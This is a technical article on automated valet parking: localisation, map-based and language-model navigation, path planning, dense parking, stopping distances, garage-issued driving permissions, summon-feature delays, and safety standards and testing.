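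In *UAV See, UGV Do* (2025), a ground robot learned a loop in a car park from a real drive, then repeated it with a typical error of 8 to 9 cm and a maximum of 21 to 24 cm. The typical error rose to between 15 and 18 cm when the robot learned the route from a virtual drive through a model made from aerial images. Teaching the route with a real drive therefore seems worth the effort, at least where the garage door is narrow.

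After a car has learned a place, the lines may be repainted, a hedge may grow or a skip may appear on the drive. The system needs to detect when its map no longer fits, because forcing a match is more dangerous than finding none. Liu and colleagues' software checks what share of the markings now in view also appears on the map, giving more weight to long and clearly visible lines. If 10 m of equally clear lines are in view and 3 m of them match, the overlap is 30%. If the overlap falls below a set threshold, the software rejects the map position and relies on odometry until the overlap recovers.

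The software then adds the new markings to the map and fills in those that the first drive missed or recorded poorly. In parts of the map where these updates were noticeable, the average error fell from 11 cm to 7.5 cm. But an update could also permanently add a temporary marking, such as a strip of tape around a wet patch. Even with a correct map, if a skip blocks the remembered route, the car must plan a way round it or stop and let the driver deal with it.

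### VLN-AVP: finding the way without a prebuilt map

*VLN-AVP* (Li, Mu and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system designed to navigate unfamiliar garages as people do, by following the signs without a map. Four of the ten researchers work for Yinwang, a Chinese supplier of driving technology.

The user types an instruction such as "park near the elevator entrance of level B2", and software splits it into steps, first level B2 and then the elevator entrance. As the car drives, a neural network predicts the centre lines of the lanes from four cameras, and an optimiser turns them into paths the car can physically follow. The car takes the only available path until it reaches a junction, where the system has to choose among several.

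A vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text together, usually chooses the next move. The tested system used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The model receives the current front view and up to six stored images of recent signs, and answers "forward", "left", "right" or "stop". The stored images help because the model is slow, and a sign may be out of view by the time it runs. In a test at 20 important junctions, the system chose correctly 85% of the time with the stored images and 60% without them.

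A second, long-term memory records junctions, destinations and the links between them over repeated visits. If the car can't get through on a remembered link, the system marks the link as invalid, and restores it if the car later gets through. In familiar areas, the memory replaces most calls to the language model. Over ten trips, it cut the calls from 1,403 to 317 and the average trip from 263 to 162 seconds.

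In simulations of ten real garages, the system succeeded in 65.2% of ordinary tasks and 45.4% of harder ones, such as finding a space with a charger. The best competing method succeeded in 49.7% and 33.6%. In 30 trials with a real car in two garages, the system succeeded 19 times (63.3%), compared with 11 for the one competitor tested. Without long-term memory it succeeded 16 times, a difference too small to be strong evidence that the memory helps. With so few trials, the full system's true success rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 78%.

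A trial counted as a success if the car stopped within the target area. The study's measures don't include collisions, so the results concern navigation, not safety. The researchers say the language model is weak at reasoning about direction and space. The system also updates its long-term memory when the user tells it whether it has reached the right place. In one trial the car stopped at the wrong elevator and continued when the user objected, but a driver who had already gone up to the shops would not be there to correct it.

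The system's present success rate is too low for an unattended service. It could be more useful as a backup, for example when a closed ramp blocks the stored route.

### Planning a path the car can follow

Once the system has a position and a destination, it must plan a path within the car's turning limit. In the usual simplified model, curvature equals the tangent of the steering angle divided by the wheelbase. With a wheelbase of 2.9 m and a steering angle of 35°, the curvature is 0.70 / 2.9, or 0.24 per metre, which gives a radius of about 4.1 m. VDA's simpler formula, which leaves out the tangent, works well in gentle bends but overestimates the radius of tight ones, giving 4.7 m in this example.

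The 4.1 m radius applies to the middle of the rear axle. If the car is 1.9 m wide and its nose extends 0.9 m beyond the front axle, the outer front corner traces a circle of about 6.4 m radius, while the inner side at the rear axle traces a circle of 3.2 m radius. The turning car therefore sweeps a band 3.2 m wide, much wider than the car. A planner that treated the car as a point would drive the car's front corner into the neighbouring vehicle.

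Hybrid A* is a common search method for finding a path. It starts from the car's position and heading and tries short moves, forwards and backwards, with the wheels turned left, straight or right. It discards any move that would cause a collision, then repeats the process from the most promising new position until it reaches the parking space. With six possible moves at each step, there are about 60 million possible sequences of ten moves, so the search needs a good way to judge which positions are promising.

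The path search ranks its options by a score, *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the cost of the path so far and *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost. *High-Density Automated Valet Parking with Relocation-Free Sequential Operations* (Choe, Kang and Ahn, 2026) uses a typical version. Its *g* is the distance travelled plus penalties for reversing and for changing direction. Its *h* combines the straight-line distance to the goal with a penalty for facing the wrong way.

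Suppose a planner chooses the path with the lowest score, counting 1 point for each metre forwards, 2 for each metre in reverse and 3 for each change of direction. Driving 5 m forwards and then reversing 6 m scores 5 + 12 + 3 = 20. Shuffling 3 m forwards, 2 m back, 1 m forwards and 2 m back covers only 8 m but scores 4 + 8 + 9 = 21, so the planner takes the longer, smoother path. If each change of direction added only 2 points, it would choose the shuffle. The penalties therefore largely determine how the parking looks to anyone waiting behind.

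Researchers have tried to speed up the search with neural networks. *NeuralParker* (2026) describes a network that suggests a rough path to guide the search. The researchers tested it on 47 recorded clips from a parking area for delivery vehicles in Beijing. In some clips, planning took longer than with ordinary Hybrid A* because the suggested path conflicted with the manoeuvre that the search favoured. Even when the suggestion is bad, the search still rejects paths that would cause a collision.

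A network that produces the whole path has no such check unless designers add one. *DriftParking* (2026) reports successful parking with a real vehicle but says the model is "not yet sufficiently reliable" when obstacles are present, partly because it had too little varied training data. For a car with no one inside, a conventional search is safer for now, perhaps with a network to suggest where to start.

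### Where in the space to stop

The best place for the car is sometimes off-centre in the space. Suppose the space is 2.5 m wide and the car 1.9 m, so that a centred car has 30 cm on each side. The neighbour on the left has parked 50 cm from the shared line and the one on the right only 10 cm from it. The gaps between the cars are then 80 cm and 40 cm, and the driver on the right may struggle to get in. If the car stops 20 cm further left, both gaps are 60 cm and the car is still 10 cm inside its left line.

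That adjustment leaves little room for error. An average localisation error of 10 cm would put the car's side on the line. If the car were also parked at a 2° angle, its front and rear would be offset sideways by about 17 cm. ISO therefore sets separate accuracy requirements for the car's position on the map while it drives and for its final position in the space.

An empty car needs little room to open its doors, so valet parking can use narrow spaces. But people may still need to get in and out of neighbouring cars, and the operator's staff may need to open a door if the automation fails. Most valet manoeuvres end with the car reversing into its space, though an electric car with its charging port at the front may have to drive in forwards.

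### Several automated cars at once

Two cars can each plan a safe path and still block each other. If car A occupies one junction and waits for a second, while car B occupies the second and waits for the first, both have correctly stopped to avoid a collision, but neither can ever move. Better brakes or sensors on either car would not resolve this deadlock.

Central control, which ISO lists among the operator's management functions, can prevent deadlocks by reserving floor space in advance. The controller lets a car enter a stretch of aisle only if the car can continue to a place where it won't block others. Cars wait longer at the edges of the garage as a result, but they don't get stuck in the middle. Reservations work best where all the cars are automated, because a human driver looking for a space doesn't know that an aisle is reserved.

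*DMV-AVP* (Islam and El-Darieby, 2026) simulates a controller that coordinates several self-parking cars. The controller tracks each car's status, orders the queue in the drop-off area, and reserves parking spaces so that two cars never receive the same one. A simulated overhead camera identifies the free spaces. Two cars, and later three, parked without conflicts, which showed that the coordination works on a small scale, although long runs with three cars were sometimes unstable. The planning software could not handle the drive back to the owner, so the experiment did not test retrieval, when parked cars are most likely to be in each other's way.

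Getting cars out is the main difficulty in dense parking. In an ordinary layout, with 5 m spaces on both sides of a 6 m aisle, parked cars can cover at most about 63% of the floor, and ramps and pillars reduce this further. Removing the aisles raises the share, but cars then block one another. A car park could move other cars to free a blocked one, but this takes time and extra manoeuvres. In their March 2026 paper, Choe and colleagues examine how densely cars can be parked if none ever has to move for another. They call their method DROP.

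DROP first fits as many identical rectangular spaces as it can into the car park. For each space, it then uses Hybrid A* to work out which other spaces must be empty for a vehicle parked there to get out. In one layout, the vehicle in space 2 can leave if space 0 is empty, or if spaces 3 and 4 both are. DROP uses these conditions to list every order in which the vehicles can leave. Reversing an exit order gives an order in which they can arrive.

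In simulated depots for 9 m buses, parking spaces covered 79% of a 15 by 12 m site, 89% of a 20 by 16 m site and 85% of a 20 by 20 m site. The smallest site held five buses, which could in theory leave in 120 different orders. Three layouts fitted the same number of buses but allowed 56, 34 and 1 of those orders. The last layout could not meet any of the five timetables tested, so fitting as many buses as other layouts does not guarantee that a layout is usable.

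These results apply much more to a depot than to an airport. All the buses arrive before any leave, the departure order is fixed in advance, and one whole side of the site is open as an entrance. The percentages exclude any road the buses need beyond that side. A traveller who comes home a day early would break the plan, and the researchers leave departures on request to future work. Computing time also grows quickly with the size of the site, from 0.4 seconds for the smallest to about 20 minutes for the largest.

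In the simulation, every bus also stops exactly in the middle of its space. Each space is 3 m wide and each bus 2.5 m, which leaves 50 cm between neighbours. Two neighbouring buses would touch if each stopped 25 cm too close to the other, and parking at an angle of 2° moves each end of a 9 m bus sideways by 16 cm. The marker system in the GV60 had errors of up to 30 cm, so a car park this dense would need more accurate localisation as well as a better timetable.

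## Stopping in time: speed, delay and distance

A car with an accurate position and a clear path can still hit someone who steps into that path. To avoid this, it has to stop in time, and the distance it needs follows a simple rule:

distance needed = speed × reaction time + braking distance

The reaction time runs from the moment an obstacle appears until the car signals its brakes. The braking distance is how far the car travels from that signal until it stops, including the distance covered in the quarter-second before the brakes take hold.

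### The calculation at parking speeds

At 10 km/h a car travels 2.78 m every second. VDA's protocol limits the reaction time to one second, and its guideline braking distance from that speed is 1.49 m, so a car that takes the full second to react needs about 4.3 m to stop. At 5 km/h it needs about 2.0 m, made up of 1.39 m for reaction and 0.65 m for braking.

| Speed | Distance in one second | Braking distance | Total |
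|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 2.78 m | 1.49 m | 4.27 m |
| 5 km/h | 1.39 m | 0.65 m | 2.04 m |
| 2 km/h | 0.56 m | 0.24 m | 0.80 m |

In each row, the car covers about two thirds of its total stopping distance before it signals its brakes. At these speeds, delay matters more than braking power. At 10 km/h, reacting 0.2 seconds sooner shortens the stop by 56 cm, while reducing the braking distance by 10% shortens it by only 15 cm.

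VDA calculates that these braking distances require a tyre friction coefficient of about 0.5 on the flat and 0.65 on a ramp with a 17% slope. It assumes 0.6 for a wet road, so a car driving down such a ramp in the wet would slightly exceed these distances. With a coefficient of 0.3, roughly that of packed snow, the distance travelled under full braking on that ramp would grow from 0.8 m to about 3 m. VDA requires the garage to allow for poor grip, and the simplest way to do so is to make the car drive more slowly.

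### Clearances and blind corners

In mixed traffic, VDA's specification, following ISO, requires a car to stay at least 100 cm from people and other car park users in its direction of travel, and at least 40 cm from those elsewhere, such as a pedestrian beside it. With the 100 cm added to the stopping distance, a car at 10 km/h has to start reacting when a pedestrian ahead is at least 5.3 m away, and a car at 5 km/h when the pedestrian is at least 3.0 m away.

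Above 5 km/h, the car must also keep 40 cm from walls, pillars and parked vehicles. Ordinary parking spaces leave about 30 cm on either side, so the car has to slow to 5 km/h or less before entering one.

The minimum gap between vehicles following one another along a driveway is 2 m, which is too short at the top speed of 10 km/h. If the vehicle in front brakes hard at that speed, an automated car 2 m behind with equally good brakes has to react within 0.72 seconds to avoid touching it. VDA's timing budgets allow up to 0.88 seconds even when everything works, so the car would have to leave a larger gap or slow to about 8 km/h.

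The rule also limits speed at blind corners. If somebody could step out from behind a van 1.5 m ahead, a car with a one-second reaction time can stop before reaching them only if it is travelling at less than 4 km/h. Driving a 100 m aisle that slowly takes over a minute and a half, compared with 36 seconds at 10 km/h. VDA expects cars to slow down for corners where a wall limits the view, but leaves the speed to the designer.

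*Infrastructure-Assisted Collaborative Perception in Automated Valet Parking* (2024) proposes placing sensors at the critical points of a garage to send data to the cars. The researchers simulated two dangerous situations and measured the benefit as the highest speed at which a car could drive safely. This measure is useful because slowing down can make any car safer, but an operator also needs to get cars in and out.

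Sensors on the car have the advantage that their data does not have to travel by radio. If a car could react to its own sensors in 0.3 seconds (an invented figure), it could pass the same van at more than 6 km/h.

### How a driving permission limits the car

In a Type 2 garage, the driving permission applies the stopping calculation. It is part of the safety chain, so an error in the control chain cannot change the limits on the car's movement.

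The garage sends a new permission every 100 milliseconds. Each one contains the permitted direction of travel, a maximum speed, the sharpest permitted curve to the left and right, and an expiry time. The garage must set these limits so that the car can stop before it hits anyone, given that type of car's braking distance. If the car must not move, the garage sends a permission that forbids driving.

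The car compares its own movement with the latest permission at least every 20 milliseconds, and brakes as hard as it can if it breaks any limit. If the control chain commands 8 km/h but the permission allows only 5 km/h, the car starts braking when it exceeds 5 km/h. It must allow for worst-case errors in its own measurements, so it may brake slightly earlier. It keeps steering along its commanded curve while it brakes, as long as that curve is within the permitted limits.

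The expiry time ensures that the car never drives for long on old information. VDA divides one second as follows, counting from when the garage's sensors start a measurement:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Sensing and computing in the building | 650 ms |
| Radio transmission | 30 ms |
| Processing in the car, until it signals the brakes | 200 ms |
| Movement on a single permission | 120 ms |
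| Total | 1,000 ms |

The other steps leave the last 120 milliseconds of the second for the car to move on each permission. A new permission arrives every 100 milliseconds, so the car can drive smoothly, but with only 20 milliseconds to spare. If the building takes its full 650 milliseconds, one missing message makes the car brake. If the building takes only 400 milliseconds, the car can move for 370 milliseconds on each permission and keep driving through two missing messages in a row.

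Suppose somebody steps in front of the car just as the radio link fails. The garage system detects the person but can't signal the car. The car's latest permission to drive is based on a measurement taken before the person appeared, and it expires within one second of that measurement. The car then brakes without an instruction, and at 10 km/h it stops within about 4.3 m.

If the link is working, the garage can forbid driving before the old permission expires. The reaction time is then between 770 and 880 milliseconds, depending on how soon the sensors take their next measurement after the person appears. The car stops within 3.6 to 3.9 m, so a lost connection adds at most about 64 cm. A system that depended on a radio message to stop the car would have no such limit.

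The expiry time works only if the garage has an accurate estimate of the time on the car's clock. The garage gets this estimate by exchanging messages with the car, and makes each permission expire earlier by the estimate's uncertainty. As a further check, the car brakes if it receives a permission that expires more than one second in the future. VDA's printed formula for the expiry time adds the age of the measurement, but the timing budgets require subtracting it. This is presumably a misprint, because a car would reject most permissions calculated that way.

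VDA chose the one-second limit so that the system reacts at least as quickly as an experienced, attentive human driver. The garage and the carmaker can agree on a shorter time for a particular car.

### Why rare delays matter

A computer that usually reacts quickly can occasionally be slow. *COLA* (2023), a study of Level 4 vehicles, divides an automated car's reaction time into three parts: waiting for the next sensor reading, computing a decision, and stalling when new data arrives before the computer has finished with the old data. It found that the slowest cases, known as tail latency, are the key factor in safety.

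Rare slow reactions barely change a car's average reaction time, but they can add metres to its stopping distance. Suppose a car reacts in 0.3 seconds on average, but takes 1.2 seconds once in every thousand sensor readings. At ten readings a second, this happens about every 100 seconds. If a pedestrian steps out at that moment, a car at 10 km/h travels an extra 2.5 m before braking.

If each permission has an expiry time, such a delay makes the car stop early instead of late, which is much safer but can happen often. A two-minute trip requires 1,200 permissions, and if one in a thousand arrived too late, the car would brake hard about once per trip. Operators therefore have a commercial reason to eliminate rare delays as well.

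### How much time a phone user has

In summoning and remote parking, the same rule shows how long the user has to release the button:

time available = (distance to the obstacle − braking distance) ÷ speed

A car is reversing at 2 km/h and is 0.5 m from a bollard it has failed to detect. If it needs 0.24 m to stop, it must start braking within the next 0.26 m, which it covers in 0.47 seconds. In that time, the user has to notice the danger, decide to stop and lift her thumb, and the command has to reach the car.

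This example and the table below are illustrations. They use VDA's guideline for braking distances, which Tesla and other makers of summoning features do not have to follow. They also assume that the car is already moving at a steady speed.

| Speed | Obstacle 0.5 m away | Obstacle 1 m away | Obstacle 2 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km/h | 1.4 s | 3.2 s | 6.8 s |
| 2 km/h | 0.5 s | 1.4 s | 3.2 s |
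| 5 km/h | Too late | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |

If an attentive person takes about a second to react, VDA's benchmark for a driver, she can prevent the collision in most of these cases only if the car is moving very slowly. Summoning also adds delays that a driver with a foot on the brake does not have. The stop command has to travel from the phone to the car, and any live video the user is watching lags slightly.

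If the video were 0.3 seconds old when it appeared on the phone and the stop command took 0.2 seconds to reach the car, the total delay would be 0.5 seconds. These figures are invented, but that delay would exceed the 0.47 seconds available in the bollard example, so even a user who reacted instantly would be too late.

*Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025), which opened the investigation by the US regulator NHTSA, mentions allegations of crashes in which users had too little time to react. NHTSA planned to examine whether delays in the app's connection lengthen the stopping distance. It also asked Tesla how the app's fisheye view affects users' awareness of their surroundings, since a wide-angle lens makes distances hard to judge.

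The NHTSA summary that closed the case gives no figure for the delay. Tesla described how the feature "operates and transmits data" in a submission to the agency, but asked that it be kept confidential, arguing that its release would harm the company competitively. Without a measured delay, an outsider can't calculate how far a summoned car travels after the user lets go.

Watching the car directly avoids the video delay, but small gaps are hard to judge from a distance. From 80 m away, a 0.5 m gap between a car and a bollard looks narrower than the full moon, even when seen exactly from the side. If the car is driving towards the user, the gap may not be visible at all.

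The user also has to distinguish a car that is about to hit something from one that is parking normally. Suppose a car moving at 2 km/h normally stops 20 cm from an obstacle, and so starts braking 44 cm away. Until then, a car that has failed to detect the obstacle behaves the same way. A user who waits to see whether the car brakes has 0.36 seconds left to react once it should have started braking. If she does not wait, she will often stop the car when nothing is wrong, and after enough false alarms she may start to wait.

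A lower speed at the start of the trip would help considerably. At 1 km/h, Tesla's limit for Dumb Summon in China, the user in the bollard example would have 1.4 seconds instead of 0.47. The other remedy is automatic braking. The ISO 4273 standard, published in 2024, covers automated braking below 10 km/h in manoeuvres such as reversing and parking. Phone delays do not affect automatic braking, but it can fail for the same reason as the parking system if both rely on the sensor that missed the bollard.

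### Stop buttons, remote assistance and restarting

AVP operators need a way to stop cars that are behaving wrongly, even if the system has not detected a problem. VDA requires at least one stop device that staff or other people in the car park can use, like the emergency buttons on heavy machinery and at train stations. In a multi-storey garage, each floor may need its own device, so that one press does not stop every car in the building.

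Under ISO's rule, a car travelling at up to 10 km/h must stop within three seconds of the command, and VDA expects the signal to take no more than one of those seconds. If the car brakes hard after a one-second delay, it stops within 4.3 m. If it brakes evenly over the remaining two seconds, it needs 5.6 m. If someone takes five seconds to run to the button, the car can travel 14 m before they press it. The button is therefore most useful against a car that keeps doing something wrong, such as driving towards an area that staff are clearing, and will seldom prevent a collision that is about to happen. ISO has separate test scenes for a stop command and for a communication failure.

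Remote assistance is for less urgent problems. Besides the basic commands to pause, proceed or take a new route, operators can add others such as "slow down" and "reverse". The system prioritizes a command to stop unless it calculates that stopping could create a danger, and it can delay a command to proceed until conditions are suitable. Because the system still handles collision avoidance, the assistant can safely study the camera images for half a minute, which a Summon user cannot do.

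VDA's specification contains both ISO's rule that a human must be involved in a restart after an emergency stop and VDA's own rule that the car resumes by itself once the reason for the stop has gone.

Automatic restarting makes sense after a brief radio failure, because otherwise staff might have to confirm a restart on nearly every trip. It is riskier after the car has stopped for a person. If a child runs in front of the car and then crouches beside the bumper, the sensors may stop detecting her, and the software may wrongly classify the path as clear. A sensible rule would be to restart automatically only if the system has tracked the person to a safe place, and otherwise to have a human check.

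When a car cannot restart, the operator first checks whether the system has recovered. If it has not, staff have to drive the car away themselves or have it towed.

### When stopping is itself a hazard

*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (2023) gives the usual reason for expecting AVP to be among the first Level 4 systems on sale: a slow car can stop quickly, and a stopped car is in a safe state. This reasoning holds for most faults in a car park, but there are important exceptions.

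The most obvious risk of stopping is that a car blocks an escape route or a fire extinguisher. An operator can use remote assistance to move it, but a fire can cut the power or the radio link, and then every car in the affected area brakes and, unless the link soon returns, shuts down. The operator then has to start a new trip for each car or send people to move them, at a time when nobody should be entering the building. Backup power for the network and the control computer would help. So would keeping automated cars away from narrow escape routes, since an operator can't rely on moving them later.

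Sudden braking can also endanger whoever is behind. For example, a human driver might be following an automated car at 10 km/h, 2 m behind it, when it brakes as hard as it can. If she takes one second to react and her car has the same brakes, she hits the stationary car at almost 10 km/h, because she has only just started braking. The damage would probably be limited to bodywork, but a cyclist in the same position could be hurt.

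VDA says braking force should account for vehicles approaching from behind, but it also defines an emergency stop as one made with full braking force. A Type 2 car that has lost its connection may have no sensors of its own to detect what is behind it. Braking hard is still the more cautious choice, since such a car cannot detect what is in front either. Operators can reduce the risk of a rear-end collision by warning human drivers to keep their distance, or by reserving the area for automated vehicles (exclusive traffic).

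The hardest case is a car that is touching or trapping someone. The car ends its trip if somebody tries a door handle, but it might not if a person is leaning against it or has a coat caught on it.

After a detected collision, the system ends the trip and the car secures itself against rolling. If the car has pinned someone against a pillar or stopped with a wheel on their foot, securing it keeps the pressure on them. Moving it could release them or drag them. Software should not decide automatically whether to move the car, because ceiling cameras cannot show what is beneath it and the car's own cameras may not either.

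A remote assistant has the same limited view, and VDA does not require a "reverse" command, so someone has to go to the car, look underneath and move it by hand if that is safe. This is a strong reason for an operator to keep trained staff nearby and to get the customer's permission in advance for staff to enter the car.

### Collisions the standard accepts as unavoidable

Some people will appear too late for any car to stop. VDA's specification, following ISO, gives three typical cases in which AVP may be unable to avoid a collision, and says that the list is not exhaustive:

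- A cyclist or pedestrian comes out from a hidden position at the side, and there is less time before the collision than a human driver would need to stop with full braking.
- A parked vehicle close to the automated car suddenly drives out with high acceleration.
- A pedestrian deliberately tests the system by jumping directly in front of the car.

The standard uses an experienced and attentive driver as the threshold. With a one-second reaction time and VDA's braking figures, a driver at 10 km/h takes about 1.8 seconds to stop. The first exception would cover a cyclist who emerges 1.5 seconds before reaching the car's path, but not one who emerges 2.5 seconds before.

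This comparison is reasonable once the cyclist has appeared, but it treats the car's speed as fixed. A car that slows to 3 km/h before a blind corner needs only 1.2 m to stop, compared with 4.3 m at 10 km/h, so it can avoid many collisions that would be unavoidable at the higher speed. An investigator should therefore ask how fast the car approached the corner, as well as how quickly it braked.

The EU requirement to avoid all collisions has no such exceptions, although no manufacturer can guarantee that a moving car will avoid someone who jumps in front of it.

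## Hazard analysis, testing and protection against remote attack

The stopping distances above assume that the sensors, computers, radio link and brakes work, and that the software correctly identifies what is around the car. Developers have to justify those assumptions before an empty car drives among people. They usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument that breaks a claim such as "the car will not hit pedestrians" into smaller claims, each supported by evidence.

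### Failed parts and misjudged scenes

A safety case has to cover what happens when a part fails, such as a camera losing power or a computer sending the wrong steering angle. Carmakers deal with this by following ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Suppliers of the building's equipment follow IEC 61508, a more general standard for safety-related electronics.

The hazard analysis also has to cover cases where every part works as designed but the system misinterprets the scene. For example, a neural network might mistake a crouching child in a grey coat for part of the parked car behind her. A search for faults would miss this hazard because no part has failed. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers such cases and applies to both the car and the building's equipment.

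VDA makes the service provider responsible for ensuring that every part of an AVP system complies with these standards. This is demanding for a parking company that builds neither cars nor sensors, and it will have to rely heavily on its suppliers' documents.

### From a hazard to a number

The analysis starts with a hazard, such as an empty car reversing towards a child. Engineers score how severe the injury could be (S, up to 3), how often the situation arises (E, up to 4) and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid harm (C, up to 3). As *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains, the sum of these scores gives the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only "quality management" (QM), which is ordinary good engineering.

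For the reversing car, plausible scores are S3 for severity, because a wheel can kill a child, and E3 for exposure, because children are often around in a public car park. Controllability is C3, because nobody is inside to brake and a toddler may not get out of the way. The total is 9, or ASIL C. *Fault Tree-Based Derivation of Safety Requirements for Automated Driving* (Schönemann, Winner and colleagues, 2019) gave the same rating to the goal of preventing collisions between automated cars and people. If the operator kept pedestrians out and exposure fell to E1, the same car would score 7, or ASIL A.

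The maker of a summoning feature could argue for a controllability rating of C2, and so for ASIL B, because the user can stop the car by releasing the button. That argument is weak if the user has only half a second to do so.

Engineers then turn the safety goal into requirements. Schönemann and colleagues divide the task into sensing, planning and acting, and a failure in any of them could cause the collision. In sensing, for example, the system might place the child 30 cm too far away, dismiss her as a false echo, or mistake her for a bag and not expect her to move.

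The researchers derive the permitted position error from the narrowest gap. A typical European car is about 2 m wide with its mirrors folded, and they take 2.30 m as the minimum width of a German parking space, which leaves 15 cm on each side. The system can misjudge both the car's position and its neighbour's, so each error may be at most 7.5 cm. VDA's limit of 5 cm for measuring the car's position would meet this requirement, but most of the positioning tests described earlier had average errors above it.

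The required sensing range comes from a head-on encounter in which an automated car and a human-driven car both travel at 30 km/h and then brake. The automated car covers 4.2 m before its brakes take effect, and the human-driven car covers 14.2 m. Each then needs 4.3 m to stop, and a safety margin adds 0.5 m, for a total of 27.5 m. The same method gives a required range of 20.9 m behind a car reversing at 10 km/h towards an approaching vehicle. If a child were standing still behind the reversing car, the required range would be about 2.4 m.

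These figures assume strong braking on a nearly dry surface. With VDA's friction value for a wet road, the 27.5 m becomes 30.6 m. The range also depends on how the garage operates. If cars always reverse into spaces and leave forwards, Schönemann and colleagues accept a rear range of about 5 m, the length of a space. *Maneuver-based Adaptive Safety Zone for Infrastructure-Supported Automated Valet Parking*, by Schönemann, Duschek and Winner, develops the idea of a safety zone that changes with the manoeuvre.

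The analysis requires limits on missed objects and false alarms that depend on the ASIL, but it does not set those limits. Even if a system met the distance and accuracy figures, its developers would still have to decide how often it may fail to detect a child.

### What ASIL-B and SIL 2 mean

VDA assigns ASIL-B to several requirements. One is that the valet-parking software must not be able to reach the steering, brakes or other actuators except during a valet trip. Others concern the garage's estimate of the time on the car's clock, because an error there could let a driving permission last too long. VDA assigns only QM to reminding customers about bicycle carriers and to the procedure for reconnecting after the radio link drops. Reconnection is presumably rated low because the car has already braked in response to the expired permission.

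An ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must design, check and test a function, but it is a poor guide to how often the function will injure someone.

IEC 61508, which covers the building's equipment, has its own scale of safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Engineers often compare SIL 2 with ASIL-B, although the scales have no exact conversion. For a function in continuous use, SIL 2 means between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. VDA requires the carmaker and the equipment supplier to divide the permitted failure rate between them, because a dangerous failure on either side can cause a collision.

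Suppose the two sides together are allowed one dangerous failure per million hours of driving, and a garage's cars drive for a combined ten hours a day. The garage could average one such failure about every 270 years, and a thousand such garages could together average nearly four a year. Most of these failures might injure nobody, but the calculation excludes every case in which working equipment misjudges a scene.

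VDA describes its ratings as guidelines, and the carmaker and the equipment supplier must document any differences between their hazard analyses. This check is useful because published analyses rate similar functions very differently.

*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) examines driverless delivery vans that a depot's equipment guides between washing, charging and loading points. The table compares some of its ratings with those for valet parking.

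| Function | Valet parking at up to 30 km/h, people present (Schönemann and colleagues) | Depot below 10 mph, people kept out (Pandey and colleagues) | Depot at 10 to 25 mph, people present (Pandey and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and avoiding people | C | QM | B for the van, C for the depot |
| Radio communication | D | QM | A |
| Emergency-stop control | No separate rating | QM | C |

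The radio ratings differ partly because the studies define them differently. Schönemann and colleagues rate message integrity, which covers false or altered commands, while Pandey and colleagues rate resistance to disconnection, after which a van should simply stop.

Pandey and colleagues conclude that operators should start slowly and with people kept out. That is sensible, but their published ratings do not cover low-speed operation with people present, which is the normal condition in a public garage.

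The depot analysis also shows why hazard analyses should be checked independently. It allows a van to lose contact for up to three seconds, assuming that it travels 10 m in that time at 15 mph, which is the range of its own sensors. The correct distance is about 20 m. The analysis also gives the brakes a lower rating because the van has automatic emergency braking, which needs those same brakes.

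### The ISO test programme

ISO 23374-1 specifies tests of complete trips, which it calls "scenarios", and of single events during a trip, which it calls "scenes". The three scenarios are entering the car park, moving from one space to another, and leaving. The standard lists 26 scenes, and testers can combine several in one trip.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Basic operation | 6 | Climbing a ramp slowly; identifying the car; a car outside the operating zone |
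| Traffic rules and behaviour | 5 | Passing a junction; stopping in a suitable place |
| Static objects | 8 | The smallest object the system must detect; an overhanging object; an infant lying partly under a parked car |
| Moving objects | 5 | A crossing child; an adult moving irregularly; a cyclist; a parked car rushing out |
| Emergency stops | 2 | A stop command; lost communication |

The tests use standardised dummies of pedestrians, cyclists and cars, so different laboratories can test cars against similar targets. The test in which another car pulls out suddenly needs especially careful timing, because the standard accepts that some of these collisions are unavoidable. Almost any system will pass if the other car pulls out early enough.

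In most of the tests, the car drives at its "designed speed", which the maker's system chooses for the circumstances, because choosing a safe speed is part of the task. If a test forced every car past a blind corner at 10 km/h, a car that would normally slow to 3 km/h could fail for a mistake it would never make in service. ISO includes a preparation run in which testers observe the designed speed.

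Two cars that pass the same test can have quite different stopping distances. With a one-second reaction time and VDA's braking figures, a car needs 1.2 m to stop from 3 km/h and 3.4 m from 8 km/h. Both cars might pass a test in which a child appears 4 m ahead, but only the slower one could stop for a child 2 m ahead. An operator comparing two systems should therefore ask for the speeds as well as the results. A software update that raises the designed speed is a good reason to repeat the test.

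Passing a test provides limited evidence about rare failures. If a car stops for the dummy in ten runs out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 encounters would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to encounters like those in the test, so runs with a dummy in good light are weak evidence that the car would stop for a child in a dark coat between two vans.

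ISO also says it based its requirements on the performance of the best technology available at publication, so the tests reflect what AVP systems could do in 2023. That is a reasonable way to introduce a new technology, but it does not establish how much risk the public should accept.

Developers use simulation to test more cases. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* notes that the boundaries of a car park are easy to define in detail, but activity inside it can be unstructured. A simulator can vary a child's position, clothing and speed thousands of times, though its results are only as reliable as its imitation of real cameras and children.

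The evidence also goes out of date when developers retrain a network or change a sensor. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) proposes software that helps keep a safety case current by collecting evidence from the tools that test and verify an AVP system. This could save a lot of clerical work, but engineers would still have to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

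### A confidence score that changes with the conditions

A conventional safety case is finished before the car drives, so it cannot reflect conditions during a particular drive, such as fog or fading light. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose a score that the system recalculates as conditions change. They apply it to an AVP system's object detection to support the requirement that a moving car must not hit a pedestrian.

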